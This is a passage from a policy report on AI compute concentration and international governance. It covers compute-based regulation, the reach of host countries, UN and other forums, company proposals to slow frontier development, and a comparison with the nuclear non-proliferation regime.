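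| Several competing suppliers | Extra engineering, smaller discounts | Any single company | Governments with power over all of them |
| Open-weight models on rented chips | Rent and skilled staff | The model's developer | Cloud operator and its home government |
| Open-weight models on local chips | Chips, power and skilled staff | Developer and foreign cloud | New chips and future models |
| Small models on ordinary devices | Very low | Cloud and internet connection | Future models, with weaker performance meanwhile |
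| Joint purchasing and rules | Slow negotiations, compromise | Weakness of small buyers | Foreign chips and most services |

A large middle-income country, such as India, Brazil or Indonesia, can combine several of these measures. Its market is big enough to attract American and Chinese suppliers and make them accept conditions. It can also afford a public computing programme for researchers, local languages and emergencies. India's experience suggests buying computing time as users appear, starting with a few thousand chips, and spending more on faster approvals and data than on more capacity.

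The Philippines is in a harder position because its clients and its main military ally are American. Its outsourcing firms could keep an open-weight model as a backup, but American clients would have to accept it, which may rule out the best Chinese models.

A small poor country should put most of its money into electricity, internet connections and training, which it needs for other reasons too. It can use small models where they are good enough and rent computing for the rest, through a joint contract with its neighbours if possible.

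Borrowing to build a national cluster would be risky. *Financing the AI Triad* (2026), a white paper from Oxford, recommends patient public finance, such as sovereign loans and grants, for countries just starting to build. Such finance suits power lines, which last for decades, much better than chips, which last about four years. A government with a fifteen-year loan would still be repaying it long after the chips had worn out. A cluster starts to make sense once local users rent enough computing abroad to keep one in use.

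## What concentration means for international AI governance

A country can rent, share or download AI and still have no influence over how companies build the most capable models. Most of those companies are American, but a mistake by one of them could harm people anywhere. If criminals used a new model to break into bank systems, for example, a bank in Accra would be no safer than one in Chicago. Almost every government therefore has an interest in how companies develop AI, but very few have any power over it.

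### Why chips are easier to regulate than software

A company needs data, algorithms and compute to build an AI model. Anyone can copy data and code over a network, so governments struggle to control either. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, identify four properties that make compute easier to regulate:

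- It is detectable. Training an advanced model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. At 1.2 kilowatts each, the 100,000 chips at OpenAI's site in Abilene would draw 120 MW, which a grid operator cannot overlook.
- It is excludable, meaning that a supplier can refuse to serve someone. A chipmaker can decline an order and a cloud company can close an account, although smuggling into China shows that buyers sometimes get round a refusal.
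- It is quantifiable, because regulators can count chips and the hours they run.
- Its supply is concentrated, so a government needs the cooperation of only a few companies.

Quantities matter because they let a government write a rule with a clear threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 90 days. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision that developers commonly use for training, and perhaps 40% of that in practice:

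10,000 chips × 10^15 operations × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds = about 3 × 10^25 operations

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as a possible "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This model would have taken about three times that many, and a regulator could calculate this from the cloud company's records without examining the model.

Sastry and colleagues suggest several ways to use these properties. Governments could keep an international registry of chips, or require cloud companies to report large training runs. Chips could have built-in limits on how many can work together. Under what they call multiparty control, a risky training run could start only if several parties approved it. In principle, one of those parties could be a government without any data centres. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which such rules would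 restrict, and the group disagreed about which ideas were desirable. Some of the ideas still needed basic research in 2024.

Regulating compute is much less effective for governing the use of AI. A company might serve its customers with 64 chips, which draw about 77 kilowatts, no more than many office buildings use. Sastry and colleagues recommend not regulating computing on this scale, partly to protect privacy. They also warn that some specialised models could be dangerous despite needing little compute.

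### Few hosts, easy rules

A rule on AI training has to cover most of the world's large clusters, or developers can move to clusters it doesn't cover. The United States hosts 72% of the world's AI compute. If American firms also run about half of the compute outside the United States and China, as Richardson and colleagues' investment figures suggest, the American government has some authority over roughly 81%. China's participation would add another 10%.

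| Governments that agree | Share of the world's AI compute they could regulate | Share of the world's people |
|---|---|---|
| United States, on its own territory | 72% | 4% |
| United States, including its operators abroad | about 81% | 4% |
| United States and China | about 91% | 21% |
| Every government | 100% | 100% |

An agreement between two governments is also more likely to hold than one among fifty. If each government has a 95% chance of complying, independently of the others, the chance that all comply is 90% with two governments and only 8% with fifty. This exaggerates the difficulty of a fifty-country agreement, because a country with no AI chips can hardly break a rule about training. A treaty on AI development therefore needs the consent of only a few host countries.

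For the same reason, other countries have little say. The United States and China could settle the terms without asking Ghana or the Philippines, and would probably concentrate on what worries them most, such as weapons, each other and loss of control over AI. They have less reason to care whether a model works badly in Twi or puts Philippine call centres out of business. Ghana could not check whether a company in Texas was following the rules, or punish it for breaking them.

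Other countries could still benefit from the hosts' rules. A rule that stops a dangerous model protects people in Accra even if Ghana did not help write the rule and pays nothing for it. But other countries may also have reasons to resist these rules, since hosts can use a safety rule to keep the best technology for themselves.

Hosts also need help from countries with few chips of their own. Malaysia's customs service can help catch smuggled servers, and a small country can refuse to host a company that wants to escape American rules. Governments that think the rules are unfair are less likely to help, so excluding these countries makes enforcement harder.

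### What a government can do without AI data centres

A state without data centres can govern how AI is used, while a state that hosts them can also govern how it is developed. Ghana's central bank, for example, can forbid banks to use an untested AI system to approve loans, and can fine any that do. But it cannot stop a company in California from training a dangerous model, and will probably not learn of the training until the company announces the result.

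A country's rules on AI use can reach developers abroad if they want to sell there enough to comply. The European Union hosts a small share of the world's AI chips, but its AI Act applies to models that companies sell there, wherever they trained them. A developer that wants European customers also has to meet some requirements on development, such as documenting how it trained the model.

A small country has less to offer an AI developer. As an invented example, suppose that complying with one country's AI rules costs a developer $2 million a year and the developer earns $500,000 a year there. The developer will leave. If ten such countries adopt the same rules and accept the same tests, it pays $2 million a year in total and earns $5 million, so it stays. If each of the ten requires its own tests, compliance costs $20 million a year and the developer leaves all of them. Having similar rules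 across countries therefore matters as much as having strict ones.

Rules in rich countries can also shut out firms from poorer ones. United Nations University's *The Algorithm Divide* warns that a firm may lose access to a major market because it cannot afford to prove that its product is safe. A cost of $2 million, for example, could exceed the yearly sales of a startup in Kigali. The OECD says in its 2026 submission to the UN that it wants to make countries' approaches to AI compatible. That could help such a startup if it meant a regulator in Paris would accept a safety test done in Rwanda.

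Trade agreements can also limit regulators. Some bar governments from requiring access to a program's source code as a condition of its sale, and United Nations University wants new provisions that would let governments examine AI systems. But a regulator can learn a lot without the code. For example, it could send a loan system thousands of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's home region and compare the answers.

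Governments can also set terms as customers. A health ministry can refuse to buy a chatbot unless the seller tests it in local languages, reports serious errors and gives a year's notice before withdrawing the model. This requires no new law, but a seller can easily turn down a small contract, so joint purchasing helps here too.

Many governments lack the people to run such tests. Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, said that countries of the Global South generally lack the capacity for technical evaluation, safety audits and standard-setting, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language service. Britain has offered other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. If Ghana relied on British tests, it would depend on Britain, but less than it would depend on the seller if it had no tests at all.

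Countries can also influence AI governance through technical standards. In the International Organization for Standardization, each member country's national body has one vote on a finished standard, and WTO rules generally expect governments to base technical regulations on international standards. A vote in a standards body can therefore affect what companies may sell abroad. But experts make most of the decisions before the vote, while drafting the standard over several years, and many of them work for large technology companies that can pay for their time and travel.

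### The forums and what they have produced

The United Nations has the widest membership. The General Assembly set up two AI bodies, a scientific panel to assess the evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments discuss it. IT-Online reports that the panel has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, who serve independently of their governments. Its co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. In its first report, written in three months, the panel warns that current safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. A health ministry in a poor country can use the report for free, but it contains no test results for the chatbot the ministry wants to buy.

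The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants. The co-chairs came from El Salvador and Estonia, a choice that Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes as an effort to shift influence away from the Western countries that usually dominate such meetings.

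The Dialogue's main product was an 18-page summary, published in September. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw views converging. One was that gaps in computing power, data and skills affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. Another was that no government or company can govern AI alone. The other two concerned AI's promise for development and the protection of human rights, especially children's. No country took on an obligation to share compute or to limit a training run.

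The co-chairs of the next session, in New York on 3–4 May 2027, will have to seek common understandings on priorities. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that including every country gives the process its legitimacy but also makes agreement on substance harder.

A separate series of AI summits has met in Britain, South Korea, France and, in February 2026, India. The clearest commitment came from companies, sixteen of which promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish frameworks for managing serious risks. None of the summits gave anyone the power to enforce a promise. The New Delhi meeting, called the AI Impact Summit, was the first in a developing country. The Global Partnership on AI, which works through the OECD, held a ministerial council alongside it, chaired by Singapore and South Korea, according to the OECD's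 *Summary statement of the GPAI Co-Chairs* (2026). The statement says the group's mission is to promote AI that is centred on people and supports growth.

The G7, a group of rich democracies, could do more, because its members include the country that hosts the most computing power and several of its close allies. Its Hiroshima AI Process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers in 2023, and the OECD collects companies' reports on how they follow it. France hosted the 2026 summit and invited India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt as partners, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Partners can argue their case there, but they don't decide who belongs to the group or what it discusses.

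Two rival groups have formed outside these forums. The United States leads one, Pax Silica, which concentrates on supply chains and investment. IANS's *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026) reports that the US government regards AI as an economic driver. The declaration that ten members signed in November imposed no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

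China established the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which has its headquarters in Shanghai. Its 29 founding members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Ethiopia and Cameroon, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The founding agreement commits members to AI that is beneficial, safe and fair, according to state news agency Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

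China also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. If 130 countries shared them equally, each would get about eight a year. That is useful for a ministry with no AI specialists, but far too few to staff a national testing institute.

The clubs are not mutually exclusive. Kazakhstan belongs to both, which suits a country that wants offers from each side.

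### The proposals to slow down

The most ambitious proposals for controlling AI development in late 2026 came from the companies that build it. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Amodei (2026) outlined legislation to carry this further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. The legislation would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators working inside the companies. It would also slow the development of the most capable models and set speed limits to prevent full "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems improve themselves without human direction.

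Anthropic also took some steps without waiting for a law. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend). It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

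On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI suggested measuring AI's ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate.

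Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining is short compared with the lead American companies hold over Chinese ones. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that this lead is rarely more than 6–12 months, so the pause equals about 12–23% of a lead that long. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, calculated that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Other companies are still training models, and Anthropic's smaller experiments continue.

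Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues on the group's behalf that making the risk from advanced AI very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter, so the two countries would probably need an agreement. Lifland proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe and whether China would accept a deal.

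Importing countries have almost no formal say in how AI is governed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, discusses Amodei's principles as a proposal for federal law, which Congress would write and for which American voters could reward or punish it. Amodei's phrase "democratic governments" could cover Ghana or India, but neither can vote on an American bill. In September, the leaders of six American technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. Even then, the obligations would be between American companies and the American government.

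Importing countries, if consulted, would not all want the same pace of AI development. Slower progress at the frontier would give the support workers in Manila more time before AI can finish most calls without them, while the hotel group in Accra would wait longer for a better and cheaper service. Both would want safe models, but they could reasonably disagree about how many months of delay to accept for safety.

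Pauses on general release affect importing countries more directly, because a developer could withhold a model from the public but still let selected customers use it, most of them perhaps American. An importing government could ask for a rule requiring developers to choose early users by their security, whatever their nationality. It has a better chance of getting one if it asks before Congress or the companies settle the details.

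Britain is trying to move the discussion into a wider group. It will hold the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027, and wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
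- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can trust that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The AI Security Institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. India, Indonesia, Brazil and South Africa are G20 members, and the African Union has its own seat, so Ghana would be represented indirectly. The Philippines would not be represented unless Britain invited it.

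Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that the plan needs the United States and China. The two countries were not close to agreement. Trump hosted Chinese President Xi Jinping in September, and the White House announced steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Days later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

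### Hosts, universal bodies or an exchange

Rules set by the few host countries would be the quickest to enforce, and according to the coverage figures, two governments could reach about nine-tenths of the world's AI compute. But having few parties makes a deal easier only if they want one. The United States and China each fear that the other would cheat or gain from a delay, and no third country has enough compute to pressure them into a deal. For now, governance by host countries mostly consists of American companies following American commitments, many of them voluntary.

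A universal body such as the UN, by contrast, gives small countries a say. In Geneva, El Salvador could help run a meeting that the United States attended as one country among many. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes UN secretary-general António Guterres as saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table". But the UN has no chips to withhold and no inspectors for data centres. It is better placed to provide shared evidence and set expectations that national regulators can use. Small countries gain most from these because they cannot produce them alone.

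The remaining possibility is an exchange in which host countries share access to AI and its benefits, and other countries accept common rules in return. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a single framework that governments could negotiate in parts and that would link risk management to fairer access. Sastry and colleagues also list redistributing AI development between countries as one possible use of compute policy.

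Sharing 1% of the world's compute would cost the hosts little. The world had compute equivalent to about 20 million H100s at the end of 2025, so 1% would be about 200,000 chips, roughly five times as many as India's national programme has arranged. At $7,850 a year per chip, as in the earlier chip-hour example, owning them would cost about $1.6 billion a year, plus electricity. The $1.6 billion is about 0.2% of what the five American hyperscalers expected to spend in 2026.

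Control is the harder problem because hosts can withdraw cloud access from a country that breaks the rules, but the country cannot compel hosts to keep providing it if they break their side. If hosts shipped chips instead, they would bear the risk of the other side breaking the agreement. The withdrawn American diffusion rule offered chips in exchange for compliance on the host's terms, since a government could double its chip limit by accepting American security conditions.

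### The nuclear comparison

The best-known agreement that exchanges access to a technology for acceptance of rules is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and countries that have it promise to cooperate. The five recognised nuclear powers also promise to negotiate disarmament.

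AI chips resemble uranium in some useful ways. Few countries can produce the advanced form, large facilities are hard to hide, and suppliers can refuse to sell. An inspector's job would be very different, though:

| | Nuclear fuel | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of danger | Uranium enriched far above the 3–5% that most power reactors use | A dangerous training run, on the same chips that answer customers |
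| Dangerous quantity | A fixed benchmark: 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | Falls as training methods improve |
| Copies | Every bomb needs its own material | Anyone who has a trained model's files can copy it |
| A reserve in storage | Keeps for decades | Loses most of its value in about four years |

A nuclear inspector can measure enrichment from a uranium sample. Counting a country's chips shows how much computing it could do but not what the chips are doing, so an AI inspector would have to look at the work itself. That work may include processing a bank's customer records and running a company's secret research in the same data centre. Sastry and colleagues suggest monitoring methods that would protect privacy, but a government would need to trust those methods before it let foreign inspectors in.

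A threshold for AI would also need constant revision. Suppose a treaty covered every cluster of more than 10,000 chips, and the computing needed to train an equally capable model fell by two-thirds each year. After two years, a country could use about 1,100 chips to train a model that had once required 10,000, and the treaty would not cover its cluster. Inspectors also could not stop people from using a dangerous model whose files were already online.

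The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps a reserve of up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, roughly enough to fill the core of one large power reactor, for countries that cannot buy fuel on the market. An international reserve of chips could protect AI users from a cut-off in the same way, but someone would have to replace the chips every few years, buying from the same few suppliers. A reserve of open-weight models would be cheaper and last longer, though countries would still need chips to run them.

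The nuclear bargain has not been equal either. Countries without weapons have complained for decades that the nuclear powers have not disarmed. India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested weapons, yet in 2008 the main nuclear suppliers agreed to sell it fuel and technology for civilian reactors that it placed under inspection. A large country could probably get similar terms for AI.

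The comparison with nuclear non-proliferation fails most seriously because many countries have little to offer in return for access to AI. Many of the countries that gave up nuclear weapons could have built them, so the nuclear powers valued their promise. Ghana could not train a leading AI model in the next few years whatever it signed, so American officials would offer little for its promise not to. The Emirates, India or Saudi Arabia could make a more valuable promise, because they have the money, electricity or engineers to host or build advanced systems. Malaysia could help prevent chip smuggling. Exchanging access for such commitments would therefore suit countries that already have some weight in AI, while the poorest would have to rely on larger blocs, such as the African Union, or on access that host countries give as aid.
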